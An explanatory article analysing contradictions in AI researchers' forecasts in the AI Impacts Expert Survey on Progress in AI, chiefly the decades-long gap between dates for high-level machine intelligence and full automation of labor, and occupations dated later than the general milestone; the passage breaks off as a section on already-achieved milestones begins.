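# Contradictions in AI researchers' answers about when human-level AI will arrive

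## What were the researchers asked, and when do two answers contradict each other?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sent it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to researchers who publish at leading AI venues. The survey is best known for its estimates of the year by which researchers see a 50% chance that machines will outperform humans at every task. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the paper on the 2016 wave was the sixteenth most discussed in the world in 2017.

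Researchers' answers to the AI Impacts survey are inconsistent. Respondents put the automation of all jobs decades after machines that beat humans at every task, give future dates for some things AI had already done, and change their answers when AI Impacts words a question differently. Grace puts inconsistency first in her own list of the survey's weaknesses, and a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), lists sensitivity to wording among the limitations of expert surveys. It is much less clear what the inconsistencies show about the researchers' beliefs. That depends on exactly what AI Impacts asked, how it turned the replies into dates, and when two dated forecasts contradict each other.

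### The four waves

| Wave | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | Authors at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS (the renamed NIPS) and ICML | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 10% |

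*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives the figures for 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives those for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 2,052 people replied to the 2024 survey out of 19,874 addresses, and the team then removed those it had invited by mistake. The 10% in the table is the response rate before that removal.

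These samples are not fully representative of AI researchers. In 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and Portfolio reports that the 2024 wave probably under-represents researchers at the frontier AI companies, which publish less and less at the six venues. This matters a lot for learning what AI researchers think, but less for explaining why people from the same sample give contradictory answers, because a sample that leans towards early or late dates leans that way on every question.

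### Two descriptions of human-level AI

The questionnaire includes two questions about human-level performance. One is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". AI Impacts counts an occupation as fully automatable once machines without human help can do the job "better and more cheaply" than people.

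Both definitions include an instruction to ignore whatever gives humans an intrinsic advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member, and both end with "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents should therefore estimate when machines could do the work, even if nobody is using them for it yet. This rules out the most natural reason for expecting jobs to vanish slowly, which is that firms, unions, regulators and customers take time to adjust.

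The two questions differ in their assumptions and their placement. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". The FAOL question, unlike the HLMI question, comes at the end of a series in which respondents first estimate when four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) will be automated and then name a job that they expect to be among the last automated.

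The survey also asks about individual tasks (39 in 2023), from folding laundry to solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. For these questions, AI Impacts defines a task as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to implement it in less than a year.

### How three numbers become a date

To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gives each respondent a random subset of the questions, asking some about HLMI and others about FAOL. The 2023 analysis used 1,714 HLMI answers and 774 FAOL answers. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should hold much the same opinions on average, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

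For each event, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability under one of two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, they are given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and say in how many years the event will reach each one. In the fixed-years framing, they are given the years and supply the probabilities. The later waves used 10, 20 and 50 years from the present, except for HLMI, where they used 40 instead of 50 because of an old mistake that the team kept for comparison. (The paper on the 2016 wave lists 10, 25 and 50.) Respondents are randomly split in half between the two framings and keep the same one throughout.

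The three pairs are points on a cumulative distribution, a curve that gives the probability that the event has happened by each year. The analysts fit a smooth gamma curve, which rises from zero towards 100%, to each person's three points. They then pool both framings and average the probabilities from all the curves for each year. The published date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

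The headline date is the year when the average of the respondents' probabilities reaches 50%, not the year a typical respondent would name. Suppose three people give HLMI a 95%, a 45% and a 10% chance of arriving by 2040. The average is 50%, so 2040 becomes the headline date, although two of the three think HLMI is more likely than not to come later. Reports of the survey often use "median" to mean this date.

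### When dated answers clash

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. Three of those rules matter most for predictions about when an event will happen.

A cumulative distribution cannot fall. If there is a 40% chance that something will happen by 2035, the chance that it will happen by 2045 must be at least 40%, because the later period includes the earlier one. In 2023, Grace and colleagues discarded 555 answers from 206 people, about 3% of the 17,793 answers they checked, because the probabilities fell over time, a pattern they call "logically impossible". They dropped another 117 answers whose three probabilities summed to 100%, where the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people may have divided their confidence among the three years as if they were rival options. The 2022 wave had fewer cases, with 92 falling answers from 38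 people. The published curves cannot show this contradiction because the analysts removed these answers as errors.

A second rule is that an event has the same probability however a question describes it. Someone who says that the probability of HLMI will reach 50% in 20 years has to answer 50% when the survey asks for the probability of HLMI within 20 years. Reporting on the 2016 wave, Grace and colleagues call the two framings "logically equivalent" except that they sample different points, but add that respondents do not treat them as equivalent. The fixed-years framing produced later dates in each wave from 2016 to 2023, and in 2023 the dates were twice as far away as under the other framing.

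The remaining rule concerns entailment. One event, A, entails another, B, if A cannot have happened unless B has. Every possible future in which A has happened by a given year is then also a future in which B has happened by that year, and there may be further futures with B and without A. So for every year t,

P(A by t) ≤ P(B by t).

The curve for B is never below the curve for A, so B's median date, when its curve reaches 50%, cannot be later than A's. If B's curve is never below A's for any respondent, the same is true of the average curves.

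A house renovation illustrates the rule. The house is not finished unless its kitchen is. The owner tells her sister that there is a 50% chance the house will be finished by the end of June. A week later a neighbour asks about the kitchen, and she gives it a 20% chance of being finished by the end of June and a 50% chance by the end of October. Each answer sounds reasonable alone, but together they put at least a 30% chance on something impossible, that at the end of June the house will be finished and its kitchen will not. She could remove the contradiction by raising the kitchen's June figure to 50%, lowering the house's to 20%, or setting both to 35%, and there is no arithmetical reason to prefer one of these.

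Grace uses the same rule when she defends the survey. One version of its question on human extinction covers the next hundred years, and another has no time limit. AI Impacts reasons in the *FAQ* that a 5% chance within a hundred years is presumably at least a 5% chance for all time, and combines different respondents' answers on that basis.

Applying the rule to HLMI and FAOL gives an awkward result. Occupations look like complex tasks or bundles of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. Grace and colleagues write that achieving HLMI seems either to imply that FAOL has already arrived or to suggest that it is close. If HLMI implies FAOL, then FAOL cannot have the later median date. If HLMI only suggests that FAOL is close, FAOL's median date could be a little later. In all four waves, it was more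 than fifty years later.

The rule applies to two probabilities only if they rest on the same assumptions, and only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that no disaster interrupts science. A respondent who fears such a disaster could therefore consistently give HLMI somewhat higher probabilities than FAOL. Evidence is needed to judge whether that fear, or some unusual understanding of "task" and "occupation", could explain a gap of half a century.

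### Contradictory, out of date, or wrong

People who criticise AI forecasts often run together three complaints that need different evidence.

The owner's replies about the house and the kitchen contradict each other. Her sister can see this without knowing anything about building or waiting until June. Similarly, a reader who knows nothing about AI can find a contradiction between two survey answers, as long as it is certain that one event entails the other.

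Now suppose that the builder finished the kitchen last week while the owner was away. Her 20% by the end of June then conflicts with a known fact, whatever she said about the rest of the house. ESPAI respondents could make the same mistake, because the 2022 and 2023 questionnaires repeated every task from 2016, including any that AI had since mastered. Showing that a respondent made it requires establishing what AI could do on the day of the survey. People may disagree about that when the task is, say, to give "good answers" to questions that have no definite answer.

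Finally, a forecast can turn out to be inaccurate. If the owner had given the kitchen a 50% chance of being finished by April and the whole house a 50% chance by June, her forecasts would have been coherent even if the work then took two years. This kind of failure shows only with time, and one miss is weak evidence against a 50% forecast. It takes many forecasts, or very confident ones, to show that a person's probabilities are poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' expectations with eighteen months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated the pace most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it a little. The comparison did not test whether anyone's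 forecasts were coherent, and a person could follow every rule above while expecting HLMI far too early or far too late.

Two contradictory answers cannot both be right, so contradiction has some bearing on accuracy. Grace and colleagues go further and take large effects of wording as a sign that even the averaged answer to any particular question "is not an accurate guide". This is a fair warning, but a contradiction alone shows only that at least one of the answers is wrong, not which one. The FAOL date may be far too late, the HLMI date may be far too early, or both may be wrong.

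AI Impacts averaged the answers to the two framings because it found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which gives more accurate predictions. It reported separate dates for HLMI and FAOL. In its post on the 2022 survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, AI Impacts led with the HLMI forecast of 37 years and admitted in a parenthesis that this figure was "biasedly not including data" from the FAOL question, which had produced much later estimates in 2016.

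## Why is the automation of all jobs dated more than fifty years after machines that beat humans at every task?

For each wave, the table shows the years in which the respondents' average probability of HLMI and of FAOL reaches 50%. Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three waves, and Portfolio gives those for 2024.

| Wave | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
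| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Published figures differ slightly. The 2017 paper on the first wave put FAOL 122 years away, or 2138, and AI Impacts gave 2059 for HLMI in its first post on the 2022 wave. Changes in wording are unlikely to explain the swings between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts described the questions in those two waves as "mostly identical".

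Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved 28 years later while the HLMI date moved a year earlier. If respondents thought of HLMI and FAOL as one event, or as two events a fixed number of years apart, new information about AI should move both dates in the same direction.

### Why the order is backwards

FAOL can come after HLMI without contradiction only if machines could do every task and still be unable to do some job. The definitions barely allow this. In its definition of FAOL, AI Impacts calls an occupation a task, writing that machines "could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people. FAOL is also slightly easier to reach because it requires only that such machines "could be built", while HLMI requires machines that "can accomplish" the work. And HLMI covers every task, including those nobody does for a living. Taken literally, the definitions put FAOL at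 the same time as HLMI or a little earlier.

A bookkeeper enters invoices, chases late payments, reconciles accounts and notices when a figure looks odd. If machines do each of these things better and more cheaply, a firm that uses them gets better and cheaper bookkeeping. Deciding what to do first and coordinating the work are also part of the job. If they count as tasks, HLMI includes them, and machines have nothing left to learn before they can do the whole job. Otherwise, "every task" leaves out something that people are paid to do, and HLMI is a lesser achievement than its definition suggests. Whether the two forecasts contradict each other depends mainly on how respondents understood "task".

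### What respondents actually wrote

The published dates come from fitted curves, so the analysis itself could have created the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the 2023 wave and summarises the raw answers. The first three rows below come from respondents who received fixed probabilities, and the other three from respondents who received fixed years.

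| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance (median answer) | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance (median answer) | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance (median answer) | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years (mean answer) | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Chance within 20 years (mean answer) | 34.7% | 12.3% |
| Chance within 40 years for HLMI, 50 years for FAOL (mean answer) | 54.6% | 24.7% |

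The gap appears under both framings in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The median respondent thought FAOL would take 40 years to become 10% likely, while the median respondent to the other question thought HLMI would become 50% likely in half that time. In the last row, the FAOL group gave less than half the probability that the HLMI group did, even though it was judging a period ten years longer.

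Curve fitting affects the exact size of the gap. Half the respondents were asked about fixed years and gave no FAOL probability for any date after 2073, so their curves between 2073 and 2116 are extrapolated. A gamma curve also approaches 100% even for a respondent who thinks FAOL will never happen. Adamczewski tried other families of curves, including some that pass exactly through each person's three points, and the averages hardly changed. This suggests that the choice of curve has little effect on the averages, but any curve still relies on assumptions about what people would have said about dates they weren't asked about.

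His rerun of the original method also helps to explain why the FAOL date changes so much. The average HLMI curve rises from 20% in 2031 to 50% in 2047, or almost two percentage points a year. The FAOL curve takes from 2051 to 2110 (2116 in the published paper) to rise by the same amount, about half a point a year, and does not reach 80% until 2843. On a curve this flat, a small change of opinion moves the date by decades. From 2022 to 2023, the FAOL date fell by 48 years and the HLMI date by 13. From 2023 to 2024, they fell by 18 and 5 years. Both times, the FAOL date moved a little under four times as far as the HLMI date, which is close to the ratio between the two slopes.

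The gap shrank from 104 years to 56. This is poor evidence that researchers have become more consistent, because they may only be expecting everything sooner. The difference in probabilities at a fixed date is a steadier measure than the difference in years, and for 2043 it was 22 percentage points.

### Possible explanations

Random carelessness is the easiest explanation to reject. Some respondents wrote absurd numbers, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years, but such outliers have little effect on medians. In the published averages, an answer of a million years has no more effect than one of ten thousand, because both give a probability near zero at any date of interest. Random assignment also spreads careless people evenly over the two questions, so if a fifth of each group had typed random numbers, the two sets of answers would have become more alike. Carelessness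 can produce the gap only if it is systematic, for instance if people skim the definition and respond to the label "full automation of labor", and then the label's effect would still need explaining.

The clause about disruption, which only the HLMI question contains, looks more promising. How much fear of a disaster would it take to produce the gap? Write N for the condition that no such disruption happens before year t. If HLMI entails FAOL, then

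P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t, given N) × P(N).

P(N) can therefore be no higher than the FAOL answer divided by the conditional HLMI answer. For a person whose answers matched the ten-year averages, that is 6.0% divided by 18.3%, or about 33%. That person would have to believe there was at least a two-thirds chance of a major disruption to science before the end of 2033. The twenty-year averages give nearly the same result.

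Researchers do not seem to expect anything like this. The questions about single occupations also omitted the clause, and Adamczewski reports the answers for retail salespeople. Among respondents given fixed years, the median probability that machines could do this job was 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. People who expected research to collapse within a decade would hardly be so confident. Fear of disaster may explain a few points of the difference in probabilities, but it cannot explain most of it.

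The same answers count against the idea that respondents ignored the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". The wording could have led them to, since "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like an economy in which nobody works, while "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) sounds like a property of a machine. Adding several decades of slow adoption to the HLMI answers would also roughly reproduce the pattern, as the median FAOL answers are 35, 50 and 50 years later at the three probabilities. But anyone who reads adoption into the question should do so for single occupations as well, where the definition is the same. Regulators, insurers and unions could all delay driverless lorries long after they work, yet Grace and colleagues plot truck drivers, along with retail salespeople, on their near-term chart, whose labelled years run from 2025 to 2035.

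This explanation could still hold if respondents make the mistake only at the last question, when they move from particular jobs to all labor. The data do not rule this out. It would mean that many researchers expect people to keep their jobs for half a century after machines could do them better and for less money. That view is possible, but the survey was about feasibility and was not meant to measure it.

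Respondents may also have taken "tasks" to be mental and "occupations" to be partly physical, so that the gap represents the time robots need to match human manual skill. Physical skill clearly matters to some of the forecasts, since wiring a house is among the milestones that Grace and colleagues plotted on a chart reaching into the next century. But physical work is not consistently forecast to be automated later than mental work. AI researcher is on the same chart, though AI research is almost entirely desk work, while truck driving and shop work are on the near-term chart. Respondents also gave folding laundry at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

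A different reading of "task" fits the answers better. Many people use the word for something short and well specified, with a clear end and a way to tell whether it went well. Most of the 39 tasks in the survey are like this. An occupation also includes vague responsibilities, such as deciding which problem deserves attention or keeping a project going for three years. Respondents who read "task" this way could expect machines to beat humans at every task well before machines can take over every job. This would also explain why respondents expected AI researchers to be automated late and the writing of a short program to be automated early. There is no direct evidence that respondents read the question this way, because nobody asked them what they thought "task" meant.

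The last possible explanation is the series of job questions before the FAOL question, which ends by asking respondents when a job they named as one of the last to be automated will be automated. FAOL cannot arrive before then, so a respondent who has just answered 80 years must put FAOL at least 80 years away to be consistent. The HLMI group was not asked to think of the hardest task, and may have answered from a general impression of how fast AI is moving.

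The survey answers fit this account. When asked for probabilities at fixed years, the median respondent gave machines a 90% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople within 50 years, and a 10% chance of being able to replace workers in every job. These respondents were not pessimistic about automation in general, so their low FAOL figure must come from the jobs they thought hardest to automate. Trying to name the last job to be automated could easily lead people to extreme examples. Some will think of a priest or a head of government, which are hard to automate in large part because we want a human in the post. The instruction tells respondents to ignore intrinsic human advantages, but it is hard to say what a priest's work would consist of without them.

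The FAOL answers are also split. When Adamczewski plotted the individual probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100, he found one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. He found no such split in the HLMI answers for any year. The FAOL split could have arisen because only some respondents thought of a job that machines might never master, or because respondents understood the question in two different ways.

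Changes in the forecasts over time give a little more support to the idea that respondents build their FAOL answer from particular jobs. Between 2016 and 2022, predictions for three of the four occupations and for FAOL moved later, while HLMI moved slightly earlier. In 2023, predictions for all four occupations and FAOL moved earlier. However, predictions for 15 of the 18 tasks from 2016 also moved later in the following waves, so HLMI diverged from the tasks as well, and four waves are too few to establish much.

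If the series is responsible for the gap, it is unclear which answer deserves more trust. Looking for the hardest case is a sensible way to think about the word "every", which would make the FAOL answers the more considered ones. But it could also give too much weight to one vivid example. Everyone who received the FAOL question went through the series first, so the existing data cannot separate the effect of the series from that of the words "occupation" and "labor". A questionnaire that omitted the series for a random half of respondents could separate the two effects.

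### One event or two?

Grace and colleagues write of the survey waves up to 2023, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts." To the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event, they regard the difference as a framing effect, meaning that people's answers depend on how a question describes the event. They add that participants may see the two as less closely connected, or that the disruption clause and the job questions may have mattered a great deal. According to Portfolio, the team still found the cause unclear after the 2024 wave and thought that differences in definition and wording might explain part of the gap.

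Adamczewski takes a firmer position. He treats the two questions as two framings of one question and thinks they should in principle receive the same prediction.

Another part of the survey gives some support to the opposite view, that respondents had two events in mind. Respondents also estimated the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions two years and thirty years after HLMI arrived. The median answers in 2023 were 10% for two years and 60% for thirty. So the typical respondent thought AI could still improve a lot after HLMI, and that this might take decades.

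HLMI respondents gave a mean probability of 34.7% to HLMI within 20 years. If AI then has a 60% chance of becoming vastly better than humans at every profession within another 30 years, the chance of that happening within 50 years is at least 0.347 × 0.60, or about 21%. The FAOL group gave FAOL a mean probability of 24.7% within 50 years. The two numbers may be close by luck, because the calculation mixes means with medians, ignores the disruption clause and leaves out the cases where HLMI takes longer than 20 years. Still, the FAOL answers are about as low as they would be if respondents had understood FAOL as AI that is vastly better than humans at every job, though the definition requires only that machines do each job "better and more cheaply".

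If HLMI and FAOL are separate events, the researchers' answers need not contradict each other. But then HLMI, as respondents understood it, leaves some work that machines cannot do as well or as cheaply as humans. The 2047 forecast would be about machines that can complete any well-defined assignment, and it would be weak evidence of when human labor stops being needed. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, 2047 is a forecast of when machines will be able to do all human work, but a similar group of researchers gave 2116 for the same thing. In either case, it would be misleading for a reporter to cite 2047 alone as the date by which AI researchers expect machines to be able to do everything people do for a living.

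### Which date reaches the public

Most publications cite only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 results. Of the seven that reported a date for human-level performance, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates. The sample is small, but the press shows the same preference. VentureBeat, a technology news site, led with the HLMI forecast, and PYMNTS's headline, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, gives the date as though it were the survey's only answer.

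The researchers who ran the survey have been more open about this. Grace and colleagues put both dates in the abstract of their paper, and AI Impacts wrote in its summary of the 2023 wave that the expected time to human-level performance had dropped by "1-5 decades", a range wide enough to cover both questions. Later papers tend to separate the dates again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2047 as the finding of the 2023 survey and mentions full automation only under the limitations of expert surveys, as an example of how framing alters the results. Framing does alter the results, but it affects the answers to both questions, so there is no reason to treat only the full-automation date as distorted.

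There are good reasons to trust the HLMI date more than the FAOL date. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question in 2023, the date has changed less from wave to wave, and it falls within the period that respondents given fixed years were asked to consider. The HLMI definition also resembles what many writers mean by artificial general intelligence. The FAOL date is still worth including because it is the best available sign of how much the HLMI date depends on the wording of its question.

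A reader who sees only the HLMI date of 2047 won't know that the same survey put FAOL at 2116. The main news from the 2023 survey was that the HLMI date had moved thirteen years closer since 2022, which is less than a fifth of the gap between the survey's HLMI and FAOL dates. Someone who saw only 2116 would conclude that AI researchers expect human workers to remain necessary into the next century. Adamczewski argues that publishing the dates side by side makes it easier for people to pick whichever suits their preconceptions. He would rather merge all the answers into a single forecast, which gives 2073.

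## Which single tasks and occupations are dated later than the general milestone that includes them?

FAOL covers every job, so its late date could come from a few unusual jobs that respondents could not imagine a machine doing. Forecasts for single jobs are a cleaner test. HLMI should include the work of a surgeon or an AI researcher, so neither job should have a later 50% date than HLMI, but both did in 2023.

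### The items dated after HLMI

The table lists the tasks and occupations with a later date than HLMI in the 2016 and 2023 waves.

| Wave | HLMI | Item dated later | Its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | AI researcher | 2096 (respondents from Europe), 2125 (Asia), 2140 (North America) |
| 2023 | 2047 | Solving a long-standing mathematics problem | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | Surgeon | After 2053 |
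| 2023 | 2047 | AI researcher | After surgeon, before 2116 |

For 2016, Grace and colleagues give the job forecasts by the region where respondents took their first degree. For 2023, Grace and colleagues plot the surgeon and AI researcher forecasts on a chart without printing the years. They do report that the surgeon forecast was later than the 2016 survey's forecast of 2053, and on the chart AI researcher falls between surgeon and FAOL.

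Respondents expected everything else before HLMI, including all 32 tasks in 2016, 38 of the 39 tasks in 2023, and the other two occupations. On the 2023 chart, truck driver is between two tasks that respondents expected in 12 years, or about 2035, and retail salesperson is a little earlier.

There is less evidence for 2022. HolonIQ, a market-research firm, summarized that year's survey in *How likely are different occupations to be fully automated* (2023). It gives a figure of about one half for surgeons within 50 years, or by 2072, while the survey's date for HLMI was 2060. HolonIQ describes the figure as the share of surgical work that machines will take over, but the survey asked for a probability. The figure also seems to come from a chart in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that covers only the fixed-years answers, which tend to give later dates. The date for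 automating the job of AI researcher was very probably later than the HLMI date in 2022 as well, because 2022 respondents given fixed probabilities put it about 22 years later than the 2023 respondents did.

Machines could reach HLMI without being able to do every task on the list. Two of the tasks are beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres "using a bipedal robot body" and beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. Machines could outdo human workers at everything without having legs or learning from so few games. Respondents expected both tasks well before HLMI, so those dates are consistent with the HLMI date either way. But whether HLMI entails a task does matter for the one task they expected after it.

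### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2023, AI Impacts added a task to its survey in which a machine receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, "such as the Millennium Prize problems", and has to solve one without further human input. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues put the 50% date for this task 27 years away, the latest of any task, compared with 24 years for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

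This is probably not a contradiction. The standard for HLMI is human workers, who may be unable to solve any of these problems. Machines somewhat better than the best mathematicians could reach HLMI and still fail to solve them, as the best mathematicians have.

A respondent can date HLMI before or after a machine's solution to a long-standing mathematical problem, because neither event entails the other. People do sometimes solve such problems. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, about a century after Henri Poincaré posed it. Machines that do every human task better should solve such problems faster, but "faster than a century" still allows a delay of many years after HLMI. A machine built only for mathematics might also solve a famous problem long before any machine can fold laundry.

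The gap is also small enough to have more ordinary causes. Each task received around 250 estimates, so chance could move its date by a few years, and the disruption clause in the HLMI question could make the HLMI date slightly earlier. I would not count the Millennium Prize task as evidence of inconsistency.

A better test is to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, including thinking up the theorems. People do this for a living, so HLMI does entail it. Respondents correctly dated it before HLMI in both surveys. In 2016 they put it 43.4 years away, against 45 for HLMI, and in 2023 they put it 22 years away, about two years before HLMI. By 2024, the HLMI forecast had moved up to 2042, three years before the 2023 date for publishable theorems, so the order would still be correct only if the theorem forecast had moved up too.

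### Surgeons

In the 2016 survey, respondents expected machines to be able to replace surgeons by 2053 and to reach HLMI by 2061, which is the consistent order. The gap varied a great deal by region. North American respondents gave 41 years for surgeons and 74 for HLMI. Asian respondents gave 31.4 years for surgeons and 30 for HLMI, which reverses the order, though a difference of 1.4 years between small groups means little.

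By 2023, the HLMI date had moved 14 years earlier and the surgeon date had moved later, so the surgeon date now came after the HLMI date instead of before it. This is odd because anyone who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 must give at least a 50% chance to machines that can do a surgeon's work by then. The respondents as a group raised the probability of HLMI without raising the probability for surgery enough to match.

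A table of tests in the paper by Grace and colleagues shows how unevenly opinion moved between 2022 and 2023. It covers only respondents given fixed probabilities and compares the years they gave for a 50% chance, using trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers.

| Milestone | Years earlier in 2023 than in 2022 |
|---|---|
| FAOL | 37.5 |
| The job each respondent named as among the last | 31.7 |
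| AI researcher | 21.8 |
| HLMI | 12.5 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 |
| Publishable theorems | −0.1 |
| Truck driver | −0.1 |

Some of this is expected, since a forecast of 100 years has more room to fall than a forecast of 12. But theorems and HLMI had similar dates in 2023, and the HLMI date had moved by twelve years while the theorem date had not moved. The theorem estimate is imprecise (its 95% confidence interval runs from about seven years later to seven years earlier), so the true difference may be somewhat smaller. Still, the pattern suggests that progress in 2023, the year of GPT-4, changed people's general impression of AI more than their view of particular kinds of work.

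Grace and colleagues think, from testing the questions, that respondents may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. That could explain why surgeon is dated late, but not why AI researcher is.

### AI researchers

AI researcher is the most striking case because the respondents know the job firsthand. In 2016, its forecast date was later than the one for HLMI in each of the three regions with published figures, and in 2023 it was the latest of the four named occupations. The 2016 gap remains when both forecasts come from the same region. Asian respondents put HLMI 30 years away and the automation of AI research 109 years away, while North Americans put them 74 and 123.6 years away.

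Other experts gave much the same HLMI date as the 2016 respondents, which makes it less likely that an unusually early HLMI date produced this pattern. According to Grace and colleagues, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a broad range of specialists an almost identical question in a 2017 survey. The median answer was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 in ESPAI. The earliest regional date for automating the job of AI researcher, 2096, is 31 years after the latest of these.

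Trying to name the last job that machines would take over may have led respondents to give later dates for FAOL. But the 2022 questionnaire asked them to do this only after the questions about surgeons and AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2022). So unless respondents read ahead, that request cannot explain all of the difference between their dates for tasks and for jobs.

Respondents may have overrated the difficulty of their own work. When asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in the category "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers in 2023. The life, physical and social sciences came next with 77, followed by healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39. The respondents are researchers themselves, and they expect research to be automated last. The list of jobs named in the survey may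 also have influenced their answers, because it included AI researcher, which belongs to the first category, and surgeon, which belongs to the third.

Self-regard is one possible reason, but AI researchers may also be right that their work is harder to automate than it looks, because people who do a job know about parts of it that outsiders never see. Respondents also skipped the question about their own job more than any other. Of those who saw it with fixed probabilities, 90.3% answered it, compared with an average of 96% across the survey. They may have found the question hard or unwelcome.

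Neither reason removes the conflict with HLMI. If AI research is exceptionally hard to automate, then automating every task is at least as hard, and the HLMI date is too early.

### Writing a paper and being a researcher

One of the tasks overlaps closely with the occupation of AI researcher. Given a one-sentence description of a machine learning research question, the machine must carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human input. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected this in 19 years, or 2042, but they expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers at least eleven years later.

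These two dates are compatible. The occupation requires machines to do research better and more cheaply than human researchers, while the paper only has to be good enough to be accepted, with no condition on cost. A person also supplies the paper's research question, which many researchers would call the hardest part.

The real conflict is with the date for HLMI, which the survey put only five years after the paper. HLMI and the occupation have the same "better and more cheaply" standard, so differences in quality and cost can't explain the conflict. For AI researcher to come later, the job must contain something that respondents did not count as a task. That could be choosing problems, keeping a project going for years, or dealing with rare cases, such as a complication that a surgeon sees once in a career. A patient may also want a human surgeon who can be held to account for the result,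 but this can't explain the later date because both definitions exclude intrinsic human advantages.

HLMI could also consist of thousands of separate machines, each good at one thing, while a job needs them to work together. This too would make automating the occupation come later only if respondents did not count coordinating the machines as a task. That narrow reading may come naturally to people who measure AI by its scores on separate benchmarks.

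The forecasts fit this narrow reading fairly well. Respondents expected machines to replicate a published machine-learning paper, a task with a specified goal, in 12 years. They expected machines to write a new paper, which leaves more to the machine, in 19 years, and to routinely find and prove publishable theorems in 22. They expected the job of AI researcher, which had no specification at all, to take more than 30 years to automate. The dates get later as the description gets closer to a whole job, but the work also gets harder at each step, so it is unclear from these dates which of the two respondents were reacting to.

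### Where the order holds

Forecasts for single tasks are mostly in a sensible order, even though each respondent saw only a few of the tasks. In 2016, respondents expected machines to answer simple factual questions in 7.2 years, open-ended ones in 9.8 and questions without a definite answer in 10. They gave 8 years for ordinary translation and 16.6 for translating a newly discovered language from a single bilingual document. They expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for students, in 33.8 years, about a decade before proving publishable theorems. Logic doesn't strictly require any of these orders, but people answering at random would not have produced them. The clear reversals appear between answers about "every task" and answers about an occupation.

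FAOL also comes after each of the four named occupations in the 2023 forecasts, as it must, and in eleven of the twelve comparisons that the 2016 regional figures allow (four jobs in three regions). This test is easy to pass because FAOL was forecast to be 93 years away in 2023, and almost any forecast for a single job would have come before it. The same people also dated the four jobs before they dated FAOL, which makes it easier to keep the dates in order.

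AI researcher is again the exception. In 2016, Asian respondents expected all labor to be automatable in 104.2 years, but the job of AI researcher only in 109. If the same people had answered both questions coherently, their average curves could not have put AI researcher later. However, only 97 people in the whole wave answered the question about all labor, and about thirty of them were Asian if Asian respondents made up the same share of this group as of the full sample. For estimates about a century away, one or two missing answers or a badly fitting curve could account for a five-year difference.

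## Which milestones were dated years ahead after AI had already reached them?

Some of the task forecasts gave future dates for things AI had already done. In the summer of 2022, the median respondent expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. A program called Pluribus had already beaten strong human players, including a World Series champion, in 2019.

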